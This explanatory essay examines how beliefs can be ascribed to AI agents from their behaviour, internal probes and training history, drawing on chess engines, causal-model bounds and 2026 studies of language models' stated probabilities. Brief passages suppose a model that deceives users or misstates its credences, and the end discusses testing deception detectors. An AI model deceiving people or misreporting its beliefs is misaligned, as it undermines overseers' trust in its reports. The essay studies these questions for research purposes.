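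In their example, a medical program chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart. Each patient's blood pressure is recorded as 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. The program is grounded, so its model gives the correct frequency of each combination of blood pressure and outcome under each treatment. Suppose doctors want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at 1. The table shows two models the program might have.

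| Type | Usual blood pressure | Usual outcome, treatment 0 | Usual outcome, treatment 1 | First model with drug, treatment 0 | First model with drug, treatment 1 | Second model with drug, treatment 0 | Second model with drug, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
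| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Without the drug, the two models give identical results for every patient under both treatments, and a program with either model would choose treatment 1. With the drug, the first model predicts 0.8 from treatment 1 and 0.2 from treatment 0, so a program with that model chooses treatment 1. The second model predicts 0.4 from treatment 1 and 0.8 from treatment 0, so a program with that model chooses treatment 0. We couldn't tell which model the program has from any amount of data on patients without the drug.

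The models agree about types 1 and 4, because these patients' blood pressure is already 1 and the drug doesn't change it. They differ only about the other three types, whose patients the program has never seen with a blood pressure of 1.

### When we can rule a decision out

By the same reasoning, we can safely predict that a decision won't be made if some alternative is better in every causal model that fits the data. To check this, we take everyone whose blood pressure the drug would change, and assume the worst for them under the alternative and the best under the decision we hope to rule out.

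In the example, 40% of patients have a blood pressure of 1 and do well under treatment 1. If everyone else does badly under treatment 1, its average outcome is 0.4. Under treatment 0, 20% of patients have a blood pressure of 1 and do well. If the 60% whose blood pressure changes all do well too, its average outcome is 0.8. The difference is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which is negative, so we can't rule out treatment 0. If we try to rule out treatment 1 instead, the difference is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8, so we can't rule it out either.

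Written generally, for a case where the agent has no further information about the patient, decision d rules out decision d* if

P_d(z, Y = 1) − [P_d*(z, Y = 1) + 1 − P_d*(z)] > 0.

Here z is the value the intervention imposes, Y is the outcome, and P_d gives the probabilities we observe under decision d. Bellot and colleagues prove that this condition is exact. If no alternative satisfies it, we can always construct one model in which d* is the better choice and another in which it isn't.

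The condition is easiest to meet when the intervention changes little. Suppose 90% of patients already had a blood pressure of 1, and 70% of all patients had this blood pressure and did well under treatment 1, compared with 30% under treatment 0. The worst case for treatment 1 would then be 0.7, and the best case for treatment 0 would be 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. We could be sure the program would not choose treatment 0, even though we wouldn't know its beliefs about the other 10%.

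Observing an agent that is grounded in several environments narrows the range further. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. Knowing part of the change helps a little. If the program moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have a blood pressure of 1, the two differences are at least −0.55 and −1 for those patients. These figures don't rule out either treatment, though Bellot and colleagues note that this bound may be looser than necessary.

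The main assumptions can also be relaxed one at a time, which loosens the bounds. If the program's probabilities may be slightly wrong, with a total error of up to 0.1, the differences in the original example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the program's goal is defined by its own measure of health, which agrees with ours in at least 90% of the cases where we judge that a patient is well, they fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If we know nothing about how its measure relates to ours, both fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and we can infer nothing from its behaviour about what it will do. Knowing the causal structure makes the bounds tighter.

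### Whether an agent believes it is being fair or causing harm

Some beliefs are about what would have happened to the same person in different circumstances. Under one definition of fairness, a decision is fair if someone could have expected the same outcome from it had they belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues show that, for a grounded agent, the difference between the two expected outcomes could lie anywhere in a range of width 1.

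For example, suppose a decision turns out well for 70% of people in one group. In some models that fit the agent's behaviour, it would have turned out well for all of them if they had been in the other group, a difference of 0.3. In others, it would have turned out well for none of them, a difference of −0.7. The range always includes zero, so we can never conclude from behaviour that the agent thinks its decision is unfair. We also can't conclude that it thinks the decision is close to fair. We can infer from grounding that the agent knows what happens when it changes its decision, but not what it thinks would happen if people changed groups.

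Beliefs about harm are easier to determine. Bellot and colleagues say that a decision harms someone if they would have been better off with a default decision. The agent has seen the results of both decisions, although never for the same person, which is enough to bound how much harm it believes it causes. In the medical example without the second drug, 60% of patients do well under treatment 1 and 40% under treatment 0. A grounded program must therefore believe that choosing treatment 0 over treatment 1 harms between 20% and 60% of patients. For choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0, the range is 0% to 40%.

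### Whether competence assumes the answer

These theorems are consistent with the earlier proofs that the same behaviour fits many sets of beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies to an agent that takes instructions, because the instruction is just another input to its policy. Levine notes that Richens and Everitt's theorem recovers the model only because the utility is given.

Suppose that the robot with the restart button first turns left at k = 4, although the button works 70% of the time. It may believe that the button works only 40% of the time, or it may know the true figure but care fifty times as much about succeeding by turning left as by turning right. In the second case, it turns left at k = 4 because fifty times the 4.7% chance of success from turning left is more than the 95.3% chance from turning right. At k = 3 the chances are 1.1% and 98.9%, so it still turns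 right. We can exclude this second explanation only by assuming that the robot cares equally about both ways of achieving the goal we gave it.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs the agent's goal. They describe their result as completing a set of three. Planning works out a policy from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning works out a goal from a policy and a world model, and their algorithm works out a world model from a policy and a goal. They say they assume only that the agent is competent, not that it has a world model, and they consider this assumption easier to defend because competence can be measured.

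We can measure the failure rate only up to a point, because it compares the agent with the best possible policy, and to calculate how well that policy would do, we would already need to know the transition probabilities. We can still find an upper limit by counting successes. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time must have a failure rate of at most 0.2, since no policy can succeed more than 100% of the time. But this limit is loose for the most informative goals, which are the ones near the switch, where even the best policy succeeds only slightly more than half the time. At k = 7, a perfect robot succeeds 62% of the time, so counting could show only that its failure rate is at most 0.38. That is still enough for the theorem to give a useful bound, but by then we would have watched the robot press the button many times, and could have estimated how often the button works from those presses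 alone.

Richens and colleagues say they aim to recover the real environment, not the agent's subjective picture of it. They contrast this with Savage's theorem, which fits beliefs and utilities to a person's preferences. They point out that we might be able to fit a world model to an agent that acts completely at random, but this wouldn't show that the agent had learned anything. But if an agent succeeds at many difficult goals, the environment limits which models could explain its success.

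A false belief can make an agent fail the test of competence. The robot that turns left at k = 4 has only about a twentieth of the best policy's chance of success, so it passes only if we allow a failure rate of 0.95. To interpret its switch as a belief that the button works 40% of the time, we have to assume that it acts almost as well as it could given its own beliefs. Richens and colleagues show that their algorithm then recovers the agent's own world model, with the same limits on the error. They acknowledge that this version assumes the agent has a world model and acts consistently with it. But it doesn't require perfect rationality, and it needs only the agent's chosen actions, whereas Savage's theorem requires a complete ranking of the options.

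The proofs of non-uniqueness still hold, but we can ascribe beliefs with fewer assumptions than we might expect. If we assume that an agent pursues the goals we give it and is reasonably good at doing so, we don't need a separate assumption for each belief. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the same assumption covers all 2,000 transition probabilities. We do have to supply the list of states and actions, and we can only recover beliefs that the list can express.

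Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. As with the endgame tablebases, the algorithm would return the same probabilities for a robot that only looked up its first turns in a table.

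## What internal states and training history add

In the poker example, Alice calls either to win, because she trusts her cards, or to let Bob win, because she trusts his confidence. Armstrong also wrote this example out as a program, which lets us look inside for the difference. The program calculates one number from Alice's cards, which rises with the strength of her hand, and another from Bob's behaviour, which we can suppose falls when he looks confident. It then combines them:

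W = a × (number from the cards) + (1 − a) × (number from Bob's behaviour).

Here a is a setting between 0 and 1. The program calls if W is above a threshold, say 0.5, and otherwise folds, so it is natural to read W as Alice's credence that she will win. A variant that calls if W is below 0.5 seems to want to lose. Suppose that in this hand the cards give 0.95 and Bob's behaviour gives 0.2.

| | Goes by the cards (a = 1) | Goes by Bob's behaviour (a = 0) |
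|---|---|---|
| Calls if W is above 0.5 | Calls | Folds |
| Calls if W is below 0.5 | Folds | Calls |

We can see in the code that the two programs that call do so for different reasons. We could also have learned this by watching more hands, since one program ignores Bob and the other ignores the cards.

Programs that make the same decision in every hand are harder to interpret. Suppose one program calculates 0.95 from Alice's cards and calls if the number is above 0.5, while another subtracts the 0.95 from 1 and calls if the result is below 0.5. If we read the second program's 0.05 as a credence that Alice will lose, we can interpret both programs as wanting to win. If we read it as a credence that she will win, we have to interpret the second program as wanting to lose and as mistaking her strong cards for weak ones and vice versa. The code doesn't exclude this reading, which is like the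 upside-down reading of quicksort. It makes no difference if the programmer named the number "P_win", because renaming it wouldn't change what the program does.

The number from Bob's behaviour is ambiguous in another way. If Alice thinks Bob tends to bluff, his confidence suggests a poor hand, so a low number means she expects to win. A program that folds on a low number would then be folding in order to lose. Armstrong suggests looking at what else happens to the number. If the program revises it in the right direction whenever Bob's cards are revealed, we have more reason to call it an estimate of who will win.

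Armstrong's other example comes from Codenames, a game in which Bob gives a one-word clue and Alice has to pick the card he means. Bob says "aquatic", and Alice picks "New York" instead of "Dolphin" because her map of Bob's word associations is wrong. The map becomes less accurate with every round. Taken alone, it could equally be read as a map of the words that Bob does *not* connect. But if it belongs to a larger model of Bob, which Alice also uses whenever she sees him or thinks about him, we can say that she is trying to understand him and failing. Armstrong argues that when a program's internal structure is rich enough and well enough connected to the world, only a few interpretations make sense. McCarthy made much the same point about codebreaking, where a short message can be decoded in many ways and a long one in very few. The poker programs are like a very short message, because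 they have too little structure to rule out other interpretations.

### Beliefs as internal states

Philosophers disagree about whether a program's internal structure matters to what it believes. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) compares the main views. On a dispositional view such as Robert Stalnaker's, someone believes a claim if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires if that claim and their other beliefs were true. On interpretationist views such as Dennett's, someone believes a claim if their behaviour makes sense as that of a rational agent who believes it. Neither view requires any particular internal structure, so neither gives a reason to ascribe different beliefs to two poker programs that always act alike.

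Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state with a claim as its content and the right kind of effect on reasoning and action. The philosopher Jerry Fodor said that a theory is about beliefs and desires if it describes states that can be true or false (or satisfied or unsatisfied), that cause things to happen, and that largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want.

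Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these views to language agents, which are programs built around a language model. In one experiment, each 'resident' of a simulated town had a file of English sentences about what they had observed and what they wanted. The program passed the most relevant sentences to the language model, which planned the resident's day. One resident wanted to plan a Valentine's Day party and invited the whole town. The sentences in the file can be true or false, they affect what the agent does, and we can use them to predict its behaviour as we use people's beliefs and desires to predict theirs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs on almost every view they consider. The main exception is a view that also requires conscious experience.

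This case is unusually easy because the sentences are in English. The numbers inside a neural network aren't written in a language, so we have to work out what, if anything, they mean.

### Four conditions for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions under which we could treat some of the numbers inside a large language model as a belief. The usual methods of measuring belief don't work on these models. We can't pay a language model for winning a bet, and it is unclear whether it would care about the money. But researchers can read and alter every number inside it.

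To find beliefs there, researchers use probes. A probe is a separate program that receives some of the network's internal numbers, but not the original text, and tries to work out a fact from them, such as whether the text is true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for what a probe finds, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The beliefs we read off should mostly be true on subjects where we expect the model to know the answers.
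- **Coherence.** They should fit together. If the model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence should make no difference.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it works out what to say.

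An accurate probe may be detecting something other than truth, because other properties coincide with truth on any set of settled facts. It might be detecting whether a sentence is easy to verify online, or whether most Westerners believe it. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained on sentences without negations. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

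There is also some evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern separating true sentences from false ones can differ between statements about cities and their negations. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include uniformity partly for the interpreter's convenience. A model might represent truth differently for every subject, and then we would have no general way to read its beliefs.

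To test whether a model uses an internal state, we have to change that state and see how the output changes. Suppose a model is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. If we alter its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" to look like the state for a false sentence, and it now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that state. Such tests are easier for grammar than for belief. If we change the representation of "people" from plural to singular, we know that the next word should change from "are" to "is". To predict the effect of changing a belief, we would also need to know the model's goal, because true beliefs would help a model either inform us or deceive us, but it would use them differently in each case.

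### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so it is a good test of whether networks form concepts that people would recognise. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes for many concepts. Some were scores that Stockfish 8 calculates, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), and 116 were concepts the researchers added themselves. A simple one of these is the bishop pair, which is 1 if the player to move has bishops on both colours of square and 0 otherwise.

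The network processes a position in 20 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers. For a concept that comes as a score, the probe's estimate is

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b,

where the z's are a layer's numbers and the w's and b are constants. McGrath and colleagues chose the constants using up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that kept most of the w's at or near zero, and then tested the probe on 30,000 other positions. They trained separate probes for each layer at many points in AlphaZero's training.

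They also trained probes on the bare position, before the network processed it, and on randomly generated values unrelated to chess. Many concepts were easier to recover from the network's internal numbers than from the bare position, though usually not completely. When they used the concepts to predict the network's evaluations, material was the main predictor early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

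The comparison with the bare position matters because a network can't add information about the position. Anyone who can see the board can work out how mobile the pieces are, but the network can put that information into a form that a very simple probe can extract. A more powerful probe could calculate mobility itself, so its success would not be evidence about AlphaZero. The waterfall case has the same difficulty, so the translator there has to be too weak to solve the chess problem alone.

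A probe trained on human concepts can find only human concepts. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for new concepts in AlphaZero. The researchers kept the concepts they could teach to another AI agent, turned them into puzzles, and had four leading grandmasters study the puzzles.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show correlation, not causation. AlphaZero might encode a feature of the position and never use it to choose a move, just as the crew in Flint's example drew a map that nobody used. To find out whether AlphaZero uses the feature, we have to change the internal numbers that encode it and see whether the move changes.

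### Moves that Leela has not yet played

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network of the chess engine Leela with the engine's search switched off. The network alone still plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess. It has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change what it has stored about one square and leave the rest alone.

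In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, even though the rook has not moved there yet.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, which altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network. They ran Leela on both versions, then ran it on the original again with the numbers for one square in one layer replaced by those from the altered version. When they did this in the tenth layer for the square where the player's second move would land (h4 in the example), the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding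 the first move's square and the altered square, produced an average fall of 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

They also found a component that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first one. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the component's other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect. A probe could also read the player's best later move from the network with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line. The probe shows that the network contains this information, but the evidence that the network uses it comes from the interventions.

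We can't tell from a knight move that forces mate whether the engine had calculated the mate or just favours knights near the centre, but evidence about its internal states can help. If Leela's preference for moving the knight to g6 weakens when we disturb what it has stored about h4, the rook's destination, then the rook move was part of the reason for the knight move. This doesn't show that Leela believes the rook move is checkmate, because the stored information might mean "the rook mates here", "the rook goes here next" or "this square matters", and each of these would explain the weaker preference.

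Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela always looks ahead. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the puzzles where the squares differed. The researchers also don't know why the square of the opponent's reply matters less than the square of the move after it.

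*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting each player's turn as a move. The network also seems to consider several lines of play instead of just one, though this varies greatly from position to position.

A network sometimes works out one move and plays another. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a repeat of Jenner and colleagues' tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead fails in these puzzles or works normally but is overridden. The paper's subtitle, "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead", gives its answer. (A prior here is a tendency that the network acquired in training.) If so, someone who goes by the network's move will say that it doesn't believe in the winning line, and someone who goes by its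 internal states may say that it does. The same problem arises with a person who works out the right answer and then acts out of habit. The internal states give us more evidence, but we still have to decide how much weight to give it.

### Two readings of one counter

Suppose we know everything about a machine's internal states and how each input changes them. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask when we can treat those states as beliefs. Their interpreter assigns credences about some hidden fact to every state, along with a model of how that fact produces the inputs. The interpretation is consistent if the credences always change by Bayes' rule. In the simple case where the hidden fact never changes, this means that whenever an input s can take the machine from state y to state y′,

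P(h | y) × P(s | h) = P(s | y) × P(h | y′)

for every hypothesis h. The interpretation doesn't have to match the real world, since a reasoner can be consistent and wrong.

Take a machine that watches a coin and keeps two counts, one of heads and one of tails, both starting at 1. We can say that it began with no idea how biased the coin was, and that its counts record what it has learned. After three heads and one tail the counts are 4 and 2, and on this reading the machine gives the next toss a 4/6 chance of heads, or about 67%. But we can also say that it believes there are only two possibilities, a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and one that does so 25% of the time. By Bayes' rule, only the difference between the counts then matters. If the difference is k, the credence in the heads-favouring coin is

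1 / (1 + 3^(−k)),

which is 0.9 when k is 2. The machine then gives the next toss a 70% chance of heads.

So far the readings nearly agree. If the machine then sees another hundred heads and another hundred tails, the counts become 104 and 102. On the open-minded reading, it now believes the coin is almost fair and gives heads a 50.5% chance. On the two-coin reading, it is still 90% sure that the coin strongly favours heads. Both readings are consistent at every step, and we have already used everything there is to know about the machine's workings. Replacing 75% and 25% with 60% and 40% would give another consistent reading.

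Requiring consistency rules out some interpretations. Virgo and colleagues show that if a machine with finitely many states can jump from any state to any other after any input, the only consistent interpretations are trivial ones in which its beliefs never change. But if we interpret the machine as certain that a particular input would never come, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what it should believe when that input arrives, so any new state is consistent. McGregor and colleagues describe the conditions for a consistent interpretation as relatively weak, and note that when one exists it is not unique.

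A similar problem undermines contrast-consistent search, a method for finding out what language models know. It looks for a feature inside the model that is consistent in the way knowledge should be, so that if it marks a statement as true, it marks the opposite statement as false. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that arbitrary features also have this property. For example, a feature could mark "yes" as true and "no" as false for every question that mentions a banana, and do the reverse for every other question. Its marks would never contradict each other, but they would record only whether the question mentions a banana. In experiments, the researchers found that such methods picked out whatever feature was most prominent in the model's internal states, which need not be knowledge. They expect future methods of this kind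 to still have trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows.

Requiring that the model use a feature when it answers would exclude the bananas if the model ignored them. It might not exclude "most Westerners believe this", because a model that relied on that feature to answer factual questions would also do worse if we tampered with the feature. We can learn from an intervention that an internal state affects the output, but the state's content may remain as open as the meaning of "dog" was for the image classifier.

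### What a state was selected for

Virgo and colleagues suggest in a footnote that broader context, such as what a device's designer intended or what evolution selected for, might decide between interpretations. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske built theories of content on this idea. Roughly, for Millikan, a state's content depends on the circumstances in which states of that kind helped an organism's ancestors survive. Dretske gave learning a larger role. In his account, a state comes to represent a fact when it gains control over behaviour *because* it indicated that fact.

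Knowing how a program was made settles several of the cases that behaviour left open. Somebody wrote quicksort to put smaller numbers first, which rules out the upside-down reading. Leela's training rewarded winning and Maia's rewarded matching human moves, so we don't have to guess their goals from how often they agree. Christiano mentions the special case of a program found by searching for one that predicts well. We can read its outputs as predictions of the data because it was chosen for matching the data, so we don't have to invent a code for interpreting them.

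A single evolutionary or training history often fits several descriptions. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and where frogs evolved, most of these were insects. Its visual state may have been selected for indicating insects, or food, or small dark things that move. AlphaZero's training can also be described in more than one way. According to McGrath and colleagues, its network learned by reducing the difference between its evaluations and the results of games it played against itself. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* says that it was trained to evaluate positions on the assumption of optimal play. Suppose White can force a win from some position, but AlphaZero usually draws from there when it plays itself. An evaluation of "draw" is then correct if it means "this is how my games tend to end", but a false belief if it means "this is the result with best play".

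The designers of an image classifier may have wanted it to recognise dogs, but training rewarded it for matching the labels people had given to photographs, including any wrong ones. If it labels a husky-like wolf "dog", it has made a mistake according to the designers' intention, but according to its training it may be right about what people would say.

### A network that nobody trained

An untrained network with random settings has no selection history. It still turns a chess position into thousands of numbers, and a probe might recover some chess concepts from them. This is one reason a probe's success alone proves little. A theory based on history implies that this network has no beliefs about chess, which is a sensible result.

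A lucky accident is a harder case for the theory. Suppose someone fills a file with random digits and by chance produces an exact copy of Leela's trained network. The copy chooses the same moves, and a probe finds the same information about the rook on h4. Tampering with that information makes the knight move less likely by the same amount as in Leela. But the copy was never trained, so nothing in it was selected for anything. If content depends on selection, Leela has beliefs about the position but its copy doesn't. Donald Davidson imagined a human version, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact double of him.

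Some philosophers accept this result. Others conclude that history is only evidence of what a state means. If they are right, we need another account of what gives the state its meaning. Once we know that the copy's file matches Leela's, the copy's origin makes no difference to prediction, because everything we have learned about Leela also applies to the copy. If we had not compared the files, we would have no more reason to expect sensible moves from the copy than from a tablebase that somebody had filled in at random.

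## Testing belief ascription on language models

People who use language models routinely ascribe beliefs to them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who says that Gemini, Google's language model, is confused because it thinks the project uses one software tool when the project uses another. The programmer corrects this in the prompt and tries again. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* (2024) argues that such talk is the best available way to explain what language models do, since knowing about their layers and graphics cards hardly helps anyone write a prompt. A commenter replied that the design stance might work well too, if we treat the training process as the designer. Experiments from 2026 make it possible to check how much of the models' behaviour the ascribed beliefs predict.

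### Whether a model acts on the probabilities it states

When a language model says that a patient has a 20% chance of a disease, that number may be unrelated to what the model would recommend. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for a probability in one conversation and a decision about the same patient in another, so that neither answer could influence the other. Their only assumption about a model's utilities was that they depend solely on its action and the patient's real condition. If utilities could also depend on the description of the patient, a trivial interpretation would again fit any behaviour.

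They then checked two conditions. First, the stated probability should include all the model's information about the patient's condition that affects its decision. Suppose a model states 20% for a hundred patients and recommends treatment for half of them. If the patients it would treat have the disease more often than the others, its decisions reflect information that its stated probabilities leave out. Second, the decisions should shift towards treatment as the stated probability rises. A model that stated random probabilities and acted at random would meet the first condition but not the second.

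On diagnosis tasks in four medical settings, the models' decisions contained information that their stated probabilities lacked, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

A model could pass both tests and still misstate its credences. Suppose it treats every patient whose probability of disease it puts above 20%, but halves each probability before stating it. The halved numbers contain the same information, and the model still treats the patients with the highest stated probabilities. Judged by those numbers, it would seem to treat everyone above 10%, which we could explain by saying that it gives more weight to avoiding missed cases than it really does. The umbrella example has the same trade-off between probability and utility.

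### One hidden number for sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single credence could predict many different answers about the same case, using 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model reads a short patient profile from a US health survey and considers whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judges one of the players. In the third, it reads about two versions of a social-science survey experiment and forecasts whether the first will produce the higher average response.

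Each model answered 16 prompts about each case. Three of these ask how likely something is, such as that the patient has kidney disease. The model answers with a number, a point on a five-point scale, or one of five ranges. The other 13 ask for a decision. One of them leaves the stakes open and simply asks, for example, whether to recommend screening. The remaining 12 present four decision problems in three ways each. For one of these problems, the model has to do the following:

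- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%
- accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise
- decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one.

If the probability of disease is p, the bet's expected gain is 4p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.2. All three versions therefore have the same threshold of 20%. The other problems have thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

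Smolin and Wilder represent the model's credence about a case by a hidden number z between 0 and 1. For each decision prompt j, the probability of a "yes" is given by

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

The logit turns a probability into log odds. The constants αⱼ and βⱼ are estimated from the data, and βⱼ must be positive. A "yes" and a "no" are equally likely when logit(z) is −αⱼ/βⱼ, and the corresponding value of z is the decision threshold. A larger βⱼ makes the answers change more sharply around the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 and a βⱼ of 2, the chance of a "yes" is 17% when z is 0.1 and 94% when z is 0.5. With a βⱼ of 10, these chances become less than 0.1% and more than 99.9%. For the prompt that asks for a probability, Smolin and Wilder assume that the model's answers vary around an average of z.

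In Smolin and Wilder's formula, a higher z must always make a "yes" more likely. Without this restriction, a single number could encode any behaviour. For example, we could record 13 decisions as digits, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and set z to 0.1011001110010. A formula that returned the third decimal digit of z would then reproduce the third decision, even though z would have nothing to do with how likely the patient is to be ill.

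### Strong models and weak ones

Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from most of the cases and kept 20% for testing. For each test case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by how often the predictions correctly ranked two cases on which the model had answered differently, so guessing would score 0.5.

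Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. The most capable scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. The strong models almost always answered "no" when z was below some threshold and "yes" when it was above, while the weak models' decisions were only loosely related to z. Smolin and Wilder also tried two hidden numbers per case and more flexible curves, but neither improved the predictions noticeably.

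A harder test was to predict answers to a kind of prompt that the formula had never encountered. For this, Smolin and Wilder used the same two constants for all the prompts with stated thresholds or payoffs:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(τ)),

where τ is the threshold that the prompt implies. They estimated α and β from two of the three kinds of prompt and predicted answers to the third, such as the bets. They also estimated them from two domains and predicted the third, and then combined the two tests. For the most capable models, the rankings were nearly perfect and the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than those from formulas fitted to each prompt.

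Someone who has studied a strong model's decisions about kidney patients and survey experiments can predict how it will bet in a game of Werewolf. By Dennett's standard, this sets strong models apart from a lectern, his example of an object whose behaviour we can predict just as well without ascribing beliefs to it.

For the best models, predictions from the stated probability alone beat chance by over 90% as much as predictions from all the other answers combined. For example, if chance is 0.50 and these predictions score 0.87 and 0.90 respectively, the share is 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. Weak models' stated probabilities were much poorer summaries of how they would answer other prompts.

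A model's stated probabilities can rank cases well and still conflict with its decisions. For example, a model might give an event a 60% chance but decline a bet that gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't, turning down an expected gain of 0.8 points. Smolin and Wilder compared each model's estimated decision thresholds with those in the prompts. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to the prompts' thresholds. Weaker models' thresholds depended on the wording, and these models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models may still have degrees of belief, but not in the form of probabilities.

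### How much the prompts contribute

These results support the intentional stance for strong models in these settings, but the prompts make the task easier. Twelve of the 13 decisions come with a threshold or payoffs. In four of these, the model is instructed to compare a probability with a given number, so its decision almost restates the probability. The prompts also include an instruction to reason before answering, so a model can write down an estimate and then apply the given rule. We expect a system that follows instructions well to do this consistently.

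The decisions don't determine the scale of z either. If we doubled logit(z) for every case and halved every β in the original formula, we would predict the same decisions, but a credence of 0.2 would become about 0.06. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by assuming that stated probabilities are right on average. We could instead assume that the model acts on the payoffs in the prompt. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the two assumptions lead to similar scales, which is some evidence for both. When a weaker model declines a good bet, we can't tell whether it overstated the probability, dislikes betting or misunderstood the payoffs.

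The content of the credence also remains open. In Werewolf, z might be a model's credence that a player called Jamie is a werewolf, or that most people reading the transcript would suspect Jamie. Smolin and Wilder don't claim to settle whether models really have beliefs, and acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results. They studied only single decisions about yes-or-no facts and left longer tasks to future work.

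### Unknown goals and unknown beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider a harder case, in which a model may be trying to mislead people. Researchers have proposed detectors for this kind of deception. To test one, they need examples they know to be deceptive, so they have to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

We can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate. If a hungry dog scratches at a cupboard, we can guess that it believes there is food inside. But researchers disagree about what a language model wants, or whether it wants anything. Smith and colleagues compare saying that a model wants to reduce its training loss (the measure of error that training minimises) to saying that an animal wants to maximise its genetic success, which isn't something animals think about. So we have to infer both the model's goals and its beliefs from its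 behaviour.

We also can't easily compare what a model says with what it does. If a person claims that a bridge is safe but refuses to cross it, we trust the refusal more. A model in an ordinary conversation only produces text, so when it contradicts itself, we may have no reason to take one statement more seriously than the other. The model decisions in Smolin and Wilder's work partly address this problem, but they are also text, and no patient is screened as a result.

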